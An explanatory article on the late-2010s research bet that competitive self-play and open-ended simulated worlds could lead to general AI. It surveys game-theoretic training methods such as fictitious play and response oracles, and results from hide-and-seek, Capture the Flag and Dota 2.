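# Competition and open-ended worlds as a planned route to general AI

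## What was the bet on competition and open-ended worlds?

Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind (Google's London AI laboratory), OpenAI and a few other places explored a route to general artificial intelligence, by which they meant roughly AI at least as smart as people. Their idea was to have learning agents compete in a simulated world. Each agent that improved would become a harder opponent for the others, which would then have to improve too. In a rich enough world, this might continue until the agents could cope with nearly anything. The most general AI systems of 2026 instead began as language models trained on text.

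### Reinforcement learning in a game of hide-and-seek

The training method behind the idea is reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. In OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* (September 2019), for example, two teams play hide-and-seek among walls, rooms and loose objects that players can grab and lock in place. Each player is an *agent*, a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. An agent's *environment* is everything outside its own decision-making, including the walls, the simulated physics and the other players. At each moment the hiders receive a *reward* of +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward, which makes this a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Each round, or *episode*, opens with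 a preparation phase during which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward.

Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns what it observes into actions (here, a neural network). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director, summarized most RL algorithms in one line in a talk that Hart (2018) published as *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*: "You try something random and if it is better than expected, do it again." When a hider happens to step behind a wall, it collects rewards of +1, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that stepping behind walls becomes a little more likely. The next episode starts with the adjusted network. The designers attached no reward to walls or objects themselves, so the agents learn to use them because doing so helps them hide or seek.

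*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent and its environment as two functions. The agent picks an action from its history, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to time t. The environment returns the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. Each step also comes with a reward, which is a single number, and the agent's objective is some total of its rewards, such as their sum over an episode. For any one agent, the other players are part of ε, so if they are also learning, the environment keeps changing without a designer changing it.

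Most of the projects used *self-play*, training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another, with no designer setting them. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the word in their 2019 manifesto, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. A process or world is *open-ended* if it keeps producing new, learnable challenges without a fixed end point. Life on Earth is the usual example. Chess is not obviously open-ended, because self-play can supply ever better opponents but the board and pieces stay the same.

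### The chain of claims

No single publication lays out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs:

1. General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different environments.
2. People cannot build enough environments by hand to train that ability.
3. Competing agents create new challenges for each other without any extra design work.
4. So competition in a rich enough world, with enough computing power, will yield generally intelligent agents.

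Leibo and colleagues take their definition of intelligence from earlier theoretical work. If it is right, an agent's training environments limit how intelligent it can become, and the shortage of environments, which the manifesto calls the "problem problem", limits the whole field. OpenAI's researchers had a similar worry. They wrote in *Competitive Self Play* in October 2017 that designers could set up a separate task for every skill they wanted, but the agents' behaviour would then be only as complex as the problems people could think up.

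Competition was attractive because its difficulty adjusts to the agent's skill. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is. Sutskever pointed out in the 2018 talk that a player in self-play wins about half its games however strong it gets.

Self-play uses computing power to generate training data, so it needs no human examples. In ordinary supervised learning, a system trains on a dataset that people have collected, and the quality of that dataset limits the result. With self-play, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better". In the abstract of another talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, Sutskever described self-play as "a way of converting compute into data". A laboratory with money could therefore make up for the scarcity of human data by buying more computers.

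The move to general intelligence is the weak step in the argument. Even if every earlier step is right, the agents might only get better at one kind of task, because an endless supply of challenges could consist entirely of wrestling matches. To reach generality, the world has to be rich enough that competition requires very different skills, and the agents have to be able to use those skills elsewhere. Nobody could say in advance how rich the world had to be, and the proponents disagreed mostly about this.

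### Where the idea came from

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the hide-and-seek announcement, places its work in a line of research that includes biology and board games. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described evolutionary arms races, in which better predators put pressure on prey to improve, and vice versa. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of blocks that fought for control of a cube. Around the same time, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself and reached the level of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go in October 2017. Clark (2017) reported that it had trained entirely from self-play, without human demonstrations, and could beat every earlier version of itself. OpenAI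 presented its simulated sumo wrestlers the same month. The paper describing them, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), argued that competitive self-play can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment itself.

The wrestlers supplied an early piece of evidence on whether skills learned in competition carry over to other tasks. At first the researchers rewarded each simulated body for basics such as standing up. They then gradually reduced that reward to zero, until only winning and losing counted. The wrestlers learned to tackle, duck and feint. Next the researchers took a trained wrestler, removed its opponent and subjected it to "wind" forces that it had never met and could not observe. It stayed upright, while agents trained only to walk fell over at once. The skill did transfer, but to a similar task, since a wrestler already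 has practice at keeping its balance while something pushes it. Sutskever had hoped to fine-tune such agents for useful tasks that nobody could solve otherwise. In the 2018 talk he acknowledged that this "hasn't been done".

### Who proposed a route, and who proposed a method

The most confident statements appeared in private emails from Sutskever to Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, and its co-founder Greg Brockman, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In a June 2017 update, under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Sutskever wrote that the way to succeed at self-play is "to become more and more intelligent, without bound". A month later he estimated that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm, he wrote,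 would take "2–4 further years of experimenting with this compute in a competitive multiagent simulation". He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

The July email should be read with some caution because it was also a case for spending, including an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. It also listed "several key ideas" that were still missing. One was how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, which is the weakest step in the chain of claims. In 2018, Sutskever publicly asked whether self-play could lead all the way to AGI, and he called the question speculative. In November 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that self-play as practised in the past was "too narrow" and good mainly for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

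OpenAI's published work claimed much less than the emails. In its 2017 post on the wrestlers, OpenAI expressed growing confidence that self-play would be "a core part of powerful AI systems", which leaves room for many other parts. In the hide-and-seek announcement, it presented a promising method in hedged terms, writing that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

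Leibo and colleagues also hedged, although they called their paper a manifesto. They asked whether autocurricula would produce enough variety to solve the shortage of environments, and answered "Perhaps not", because a sequence of challenges can repeat itself. They gave cooperation nearly as much room as competition. They concluded that other researchers were leaving out the interactions between agents, and that a programme that reproduces individual abilities such as memory, attention and planning is "likely incomplete" without them. Four years later, Leibo and an entirely different set of co-authors made the point more firmly in *No agent is an island* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023), writing that "understanding intelligence demands a multi-agent context". That claim does not imply that competition alone will build a general AI.

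### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed the most explicit full route to general AI. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, objected that most researchers in the field invent one building block of intelligence at a time, on the unspoken assumption that somebody will eventually fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune called this the manual approach and suspected that combining the pieces would take something like the Apollo programme. The alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It needs three "pillars": a search for good neural network architectures, a way of learning the learning algorithm itself, and automatic generation of the environments in which agents train.

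One argument for this is historical. Computer vision researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the visual features by hand and let the system learn the rest, and from about 2012 let it learn everything, which worked best. Clune expected the same to happen to the machinery of machine learning. The other argument is that the approach has already succeeded once, since Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and it produced the human mind. But Clune conceded that evolution had used "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success doesn't show that researchers could repeat it with the computation available to them. The research question was therefore which ingredients of evolution a much smaller computation could reproduce.

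Clune thought environments had to keep changing for agents to become general, so he did not see competition in a fixed world as a route to generality. Agents trained by self-play had mastered Go and done well at the video game Dota, but no amount of playing either game would teach an agent to drive, write poetry or do science, because only the players change in those games.

For any very ambitious goal, Clune rejected the idea of generating whichever environments most raise the agents' scores on a test of intelligence. Such a test gives no signal until the learner is already fairly clever. For example, nobody could breed bacteria towards human intelligence by selecting the ones with the best IQ scores. Even once the test gives a signal, following it may lead to a dead end. Clune preferred to generate an ever-growing set of challenges along with agents that solve them, much as the arrival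 of gazelles made room for cheetahs and cheetahs made room for the microbes that live inside them. General AI would eventually emerge as the solution to one or more of these challenges. But an environment generator also needs some measure of success, and Clune wrote "I do not have an answer" about what that should be. This measure was the central component of the most detailed plan of the period, and it belonged to the pillar that Clune considered the hardest.

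Clune predicted that the manual approach would probably produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He thought an AI-GA was more likely to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". He has not given up on the idea, and in December 2025 he gave a keynote titled *Self-improving AI via Open-Ended Algorithms*.

### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues, all at DeepMind, proposed the other full route, in which competition has no special place. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its various abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In a complicated world, even a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger needs many abilities. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember where they are and perhaps bluff other squirrels about the location. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful RL agents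 in complex environments will, in practice, develop sophisticated intelligence. If that is correct, it offers "a complete pathway towards the implementation of artificial general intelligence".

Silver and colleagues depart from the chain of claims in two places. They want a single rich environment with a single reward, and treat other agents as just another part of that environment, whereas Leibo and colleagues want many environments. They also think the details of the environment matter little, while Clune thought finding the right environments was most of the problem. In their view, different worlds would produce different kinds of intelligence, but some kind would emerge in any of them.

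Silver and colleagues also considered whether a large enough body of existing data could replace live trial and error. They thought it would suffice only for problems whose solutions were already largely in the data.

Critics replied quickly. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeated assertions instead of giving specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal response, objected to reducing every goal to one number. The charge of vagueness has some force against the hypothesis about intelligence in general, because one can always find, after the fact, some reward that a given behaviour maximises. Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection and said they were making a stronger claim, that the abilities would arise from pursuing many ordinary rewards, without being asked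 for. The conjecture about RL agents is easier to test. Silver and colleagues supported it with evidence from Go, chess, Atari games and robotic grasping, which they admitted were "far narrower in scope" than the natural world. They offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so the conjecture could hold even if an agent needed as much as evolution did and was therefore useless in practice.

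## How does competition supply a curriculum, and why does it stall?

Leibo and colleagues open their manifesto with a game in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Then a second player joins and adds a white stone after each black one. The white stones block Black's expansion, the old solution stops working, and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The board and the aim of surrounding territory haven't changed, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

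### Rivals and free riders

An RL agent normally faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that has worked best so far, and exploring, which means trying one that looks worse in case it turns out better. If it explores too little, it gets stuck in a *local optimum*, a mediocre behaviour that every small change makes worse. Leibo and colleagues argue that a changing environment can get the agent out without deliberate exploration. Once an opponent learns to counter the agent's usual strategy, that strategy earns less reward, and an agent that only exploits will switch to another. They call this "exploration by exploitation". A change in environment can also allow new behaviours to succeed. For example, an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island can feed in ways that would have failed among its competitors on the mainland.

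In a simulated world, an agent can't switch strategy just by deciding to. To defend, it has to find a long sequence of turns and steps that amounts to defending, and each time the opponent changes its approach, the agent has another such sequence to learn. This is why the manifesto links competition to new abilities, and not just to reshuffling old moves.

The manifesto separates challenges that come from rivals (*exogenous* ones) from challenges that come from conflict inside a group (*endogenous* ones). A shared pasture is the standard example of an endogenous challenge. Each herder gains by grazing one more animal and bears only part of the damage, so the herders ruin the pasture, and no single herder can prevent this by holding back. The group can prevent it by punishing overgrazing, but punishment takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to somebody else. The group then has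 to get its members to enforce the rules, and after that it has to monitor the enforcers. Leibo and colleagues think such a series of problems can keep growing in scope, which would make it an autocurriculum too. They saw hints of this in earlier RL experiments, in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a common resource.

Most of the theory, however, concerns two rivals in a zero-sum game.

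### Why an equal opponent teaches the most

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the value of a well-matched opponent with the Elo rating system, which chess and Go players use. Each player v has a rating f(v), and the chance that v beats w depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

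Here α is a positive constant that sets the scale of the S-shaped curve. An agent learns from small changes that make it win a little more often, so its learning signal depends on the curve's slope, which is α·p·(1 − p) for an agent that wins with probability p. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 in an even match but about 0.01 when the agent wins 99% of its games, so the same improvement in skill then produces a signal about 25 times weaker. The slope is just as flat for an agent that loses 99% of its games. A fixed opponent therefore stops being useful once the agent is much stronger than it, while self-play keeps the agent on the steepest part of the curve.

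### Going round in circles

Self-play relies on the assumption that if each new version of an agent beats the one before, it also beats all the earlier ones. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where self-play can produce what Leibo and colleagues describe as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". Suppose an agent always plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. Each version beats the previous one, but after three updates the agent is back where it started.

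In 1951, George Brown published a remedy called *fictitious play*. In each round, each player assumes that the opponent will choose moves at random, with the same frequencies as in the rounds so far, and plays the best response. The course notes *Fictitious Play* work through rock-paper-scissors with Player 1 starting on rock and Player 2 on scissors. The averages in the table are each player's shares of rock, paper and scissors up to and including each round.

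| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.00 |
| 2 | rock | paper | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 |
| 4 | scissors | rock | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.34 |

Before round 3, Player 2 has played scissors once and paper once. Against that mixture, rock would break even, paper would lose half a point per round on average, and scissors would gain half a point, so Player 1 switches to scissors. Player 2 has seen only rock and sticks with paper. By round 4, Player 2 has seen two rocks and one scissors. Rock and paper are now equally good replies, and the program happens to pick rock.

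After 1,000 rounds, both players' averages are close to one third for each move. That is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But only the averages settle down, while the players keep cycling through the moves in longer and longer runs of the same move. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each move's run is three plays longer than in the previous cycle.

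This makes the method slow. In rock-paper-scissors, the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the method converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Abernethy and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily slower. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/t^(1/k). At k = 8, the game has 76 moves per player, and halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. In the RL version of fictitious play, each round requires training another neural network.

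The guarantee also applies only to zero-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Training agents in a society with partly shared interests, as the manifesto proposed, therefore could not rely on averaging to stop the cycles.

### Ranked strategies and circular ones

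Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let φ(v, w) be positive if agent v tends to beat agent w, and negative if it tends to lose. A game is *transitive* if each agent v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for every pair of agents. It is *cyclic* if every agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents, so its wins against some are offset by losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because it has no transitive part.

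Self-play makes progress on the transitive part. The cyclic part has no best agent, so "make the agent better" isn't a well-defined goal there. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore changed the goal to building a population of agents that together cover the game's distinct strategies.

DeepMind already had a general recipe for this, from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They called it *policy-space response oracles*, where an "oracle" is any training routine that returns a good response to given opponents. It works as follows:

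1. Give each player a pool containing one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play all combinations of policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to assign each policy in the pool a probability. The result is a mixture of policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by RL against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the pools, fill in the missing scores and go back to step 3.

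The opponents in step 4 do not learn, so the new policy faces a stable environment and any RL algorithm can train it. The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. If it puts all the probability on the newest policy, the agent trains against its latest version, as in self-play. Giving every policy equal probability produces fictitious play, and using a Nash equilibrium of the table produces an older algorithm called *double oracle*.

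Double oracle escapes the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. So far the sequence is the same as in self-play. But the pool now holds all three moves, its equilibrium is one third of each, and no new policy can beat that mixture, so training stops there instead of returning to rock. To get there, the algorithm had to collect every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that larger games can also require this in the worst case, but they cite evidence that many games need only a small share of their strategies.

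They also measured what happens without a pool. Two agents learned laser tag together in a small maze, scoring a point for each successful tag. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random starting numbers, then paired agents from different runs. These mixed pairs scored 34.2% less than pairs that had trained together on the smallest map and 71.7% less on the largest, because each agent had adapted to its partner's habits. An approximate version of response oracles cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In two simpler games, collecting apples and finding a path, mixed pairs scored almost as well even without this method, presumably because the agents had little need to react to each other.

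The researchers used an approximation because the full table grows fast. With K policies for each of n players, it has Kⁿ entries, or ten billion for ten players with ten policies each. The approximation fixes the number of generations in advance, trains them in parallel and doesn't use the table.

Balduzzi and colleagues later added a rule to keep the pool varied, under which each useful agent trains only against opponents that it already beats or ties. The rule ignores agents' weaknesses because repairing them makes the population more alike. Training rock to do better against paper, for example, makes it more like scissors. They tested the rule on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide a budget of coins over several areas and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. For the same amount of training, their method produced stronger populations than fictitious play,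 double oracle or self-play. Self-play's final agent did worst, but much of self-play's weakness in that game came from discarding earlier agents. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed both fictitious play and double oracle.

Researchers are still developing response oracles. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies, in the form of code.

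### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in a real game form the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that height that beat one another in circles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because it holds huge numbers of mediocre strategies, each with its own strengths and blind spots. The top narrows because, among the strongest players, skill decides most games and style matters less.

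"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill, in which each strategy beats the next, can be extremely long. Suppose that both players can use their early moves to signal a number to each other while either could still win. One can then write a family of strategies, each with its own number. Each strategy signals its number, reads the opponent's, checks a fixed list for which of the two should win, and plays the rest of the game to produce that result. The list can contain any pattern, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe leaves enough room to signal for 47 such strategies. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 binary digits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

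Nobody would ever play these strategies, and the proof covers only the middle of the spinning top, so the evidence for the overall shape is experimental. For most of their nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and played them all against each other. Every tested game that people play for fun showed the shape, but Colonel Blotto did not. In Blotto, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill.

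The shape matters for training because a population can stop cycling among strategies and improve if it is large enough to cover all the styles at its skill level. To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but above some critical size, training nearly always reached the strongest strategies. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size was enough in a purely cyclic one. A population that starts at a higher skill level, for instance by imitating good human players, has fewer styles to cover. Even so, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, needed elaborate matchmaking against past opponents.

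This helps competition in games like Go more than it helps the larger plan. The critical size can't be known without searching the whole game. More importantly, Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the shape to what makes games enjoyable, which is that players can feel themselves improving and can choose among different styles. A world that researchers invent for training agents has not been through centuries of selection by human players, so it might be shaped more like Blotto. Even in a game that does narrow toward the peak, the curriculum narrows too, because agents near the peak have fewer and fewer new styles to answer.

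### Why an Elo rating cannot show a cycle

Researchers usually chart progress with a curve of Elo ratings, but the curve does not reveal when training has begun to go in circles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo gives paper a 50% chance against rock, although paper always wins. This happens because, when all players meet equally often, the ratings depend only on each player's total wins, and many different patterns of results have the same totals. The ratings can also rise without overall progress. If each new version plays only its predecessor and wins, the ratings will keep climbing, even if the versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

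The problem arose with real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one using its "value" network and the other its "policy" network, and at an older program called Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

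Each of the three programs tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other, and Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Adding two numbers per program to represent its style changed the predictions to 72%, 98% and 55%, with the right favourite each time.

The choice of opponents can also distort ratings, since an agent's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. This is a danger for *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, if it uses Elo to decide which are strong. Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example in which Player 1 narrowly beats both others, while Player 2 crushes Player 3. Player 2 can end up with a higher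 rating than Player 1 despite losing to Player 1.

### Forgetting, running out and cultural memory

Cycles can also come from the learner. A neural network that trains against new opponents may forget how to beat old ones, so tactics that died out long ago start to work again. The usual protection is to keep playing against many varied past versions. Leibo and colleagues note that some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard move sequences used by human experts, then dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because those it dropped were inferior.

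Competition can also stall by settling at an equilibrium, which Leibo and colleagues expect in games with few possible strategies. Neither player then has any reason to change, like the solitary player who has filled the edge of the Go board. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play keeps finding new ones for a very long time, but their number is still finite. One response is to keep disturbing the equilibrium. In *Malthusian reinforcement learning*, an algorithm from Leibo and others, successful groups of agents grow in number, and the crowding makes their old habits less rewarding.

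Even an endless supply of challenges would not ensure that skills build on one another. Other animals compete as well, Leibo and colleagues observe, and nothing in the mechanism is special to humans, yet only humans have accumulated innovation upon innovation. Their explanation is that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy useful inventions from each other, the inventions let the population grow, and a larger population both competes harder and is less likely to lose a craft when its last master dies. (They also describe a second loop, in which societies punish aggression and so become more cooperative.)

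A pool of past opponents preserves old challenges, which stops agents from cycling through the same strategies, but it doesn't pass on skills. Lanctot and colleagues encountered this problem with response oracles, where a new policy that starts from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour its predecessors had mastered. Leibo and colleagues listed how to produce cumulative culture among artificial agents as one of their open questions.

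## What did self-play achieve in Capture the Flag and Dota 2?

By 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI had each taken self-play from board games to a team video game, in which players see only part of the world and have to cooperate with teammates against opponents. DeepMind chose capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a strategy game with professional teams and prize money in the tens of millions of dollars. Both laboratories eventually produced agents that beat very good human players. DeepMind's experiment is the better test of generality because its agents had to play on maps they had never seen, while OpenAI put nearly all its effort into reaching the top level of play on Dota 2's single map.

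### Thirty agents and a new map every game

In capture the flag, each of two teams has a flag at its base. To score, a player has to touch the opposing flag, carry it back to their own base and touch their own team's flag while it is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag two against two. Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image of what was in front of it 15 times a second, and chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. Teammates couldn't send each other messages, so they could only watch each other play. The map changed from game to game, and was either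 an indoor maze newly generated by a program or a hilly outdoor landscape from a stock of about 1,000.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each game they picked one agent at random, drew three more that were likely to be of similar skill, and split the four into two teams at random. If p is the estimated probability that the first agent would beat a given candidate, the candidate's chance of selection was proportional to

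exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

A candidate that the first agent would beat five times out of six was therefore about one-seventh as likely to be picked for the match as an equally strong one. This follows the argument that agents learn the most from close matches. Changing partners and opponents also protected the agents from adapting to one partner's habits, which had happened to the laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues.

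### Rewards that evolve

Each agent takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, which ends in a single result. Agents rewarded only for that result learned nothing. The usual remedy is to reward useful events along the way. Quake's scoring system, for example, gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying one and 1 for picking one up. But nobody knows in advance which point values lead to the most wins. An agent rewarded too much for tagging might chase opponents and neglect the flags.

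Jaderberg and colleagues let a second process adjust the points. They listed 13 events, such as "I picked up the flag" and "opponents captured the flag", and gave each agent its own table w, which assigns a number to every event ρ. These numbers are the agent's *internal reward*. Training then ran on two levels:

- **Inner level:** RL changes the agent's network so as to maximise its expected total internal reward, Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ). The factor γ = 0.99 makes a reward count for slightly less the later it comes.
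- **Outer level:** population-based training changes the table w, along with settings such as the learning rate, so as to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

On the outer level, the system periodically compared two agents' ratings. If one agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's network, reward table and settings. Each number in the copied table then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent had to play at least 1,000 games before its table could change again, so that RL had time to adapt to the new rewards. This way, tables that led to more wins spread through the population.

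The reward for picking up the opposing flag was high early in training and fell later, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Early in training, the agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a familiar human tactic. Midway through, they often followed their teammates, then largely stopped. Towards the end, they defended their own base more.

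The researchers chose the 13 events and decided whether each started with a positive or a negative value. Because evolution changed these values by 20% at a time, it could adjust how much an event counted but never turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward. Even so, competition raised the reward for attacking opponents, although nobody had specified that it should. This is relevant to the later question of which drives emerge from competition.

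The finished agent, which DeepMind called For The Win, overtook average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. It trained for 450,000 games, or roughly four years of continuous play. An agent trained by ordinary self-play, with Quake's fixed points as its reward, levelled off below the strong humans. Evolved rewards explain only part of this gap, because the finished agent also had a population of partners and a network with one part that updated quickly and another that updated slowly.

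### Forty players and two professional testers

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, published in *Science*, compared the agents with people in a tournament for 40 players with experience of first-person games. They mixed people and agents into random teams, didn't tell the players which was which, and didn't let them talk. On maps new to everybody, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5% of the time. In a survey, the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

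Strangers who are not allowed to talk to each other are not the strongest possible human team, so the researchers also asked two professional games testers, who could communicate freely, to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. The testers started on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on, and after six hours they were winning consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' usual routes and coordinated their captures to avoid them. When the map then changed with every game, they could not find a reliable strategy. After twelve hours of practice they were winning only 25% of games and drawing 6.3%.

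The 25% figure is good evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar maps, but their defeats on the fixed map matter as much for the larger plan. The humans learned a great deal in six hours, including the agents' routes. The agents' networks did not change during the test, so the agents could not learn from game to game that their opponents had worked out these routes.

The agents won partly because they reacted faster and aimed better than humans, but quick reactions don't explain most of the result. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48%. (Humans had sharper images and finer controls, which probably explains why they made far more long-range tags.) When the researchers cut the agents' accuracy to roughly human levels by discarding some of their hits, the agents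 still won more often than people did. For the *Science* version, the team also trained agents that saw everything with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and the testers won 30%.

### Five copies of one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold and experience that make the hero stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a team with five copies of the same neural network, one per hero. Each copy makes about 20,000 decisions in a game lasting about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

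The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. Each older version i had a quality score qᵢ and was chosen with probability proportional to e^(qᵢ). A version's score fell when it lost to the current agent and stayed the same when it won, so versions that could still win remained in use, while those that kept losing were chosen less and less often. The system drew mainly on recent versions when the agent was improving quickly, and on much older ones when progress slowed.

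OpenAI set the rewards by hand, using team members' knowledge of the game. Winning added 5 points, destroying a barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying subtracted 1. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill would otherwise have made it too attractive. To keep the game zero-sum, the system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that rewards from that stage would otherwise have outweighed the early ones.

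These rewards sped up learning but may not have been essential. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues based the agent's reward only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written bot consistently, whereas DeepMind's agents had learned nothing from wins and losses alone.

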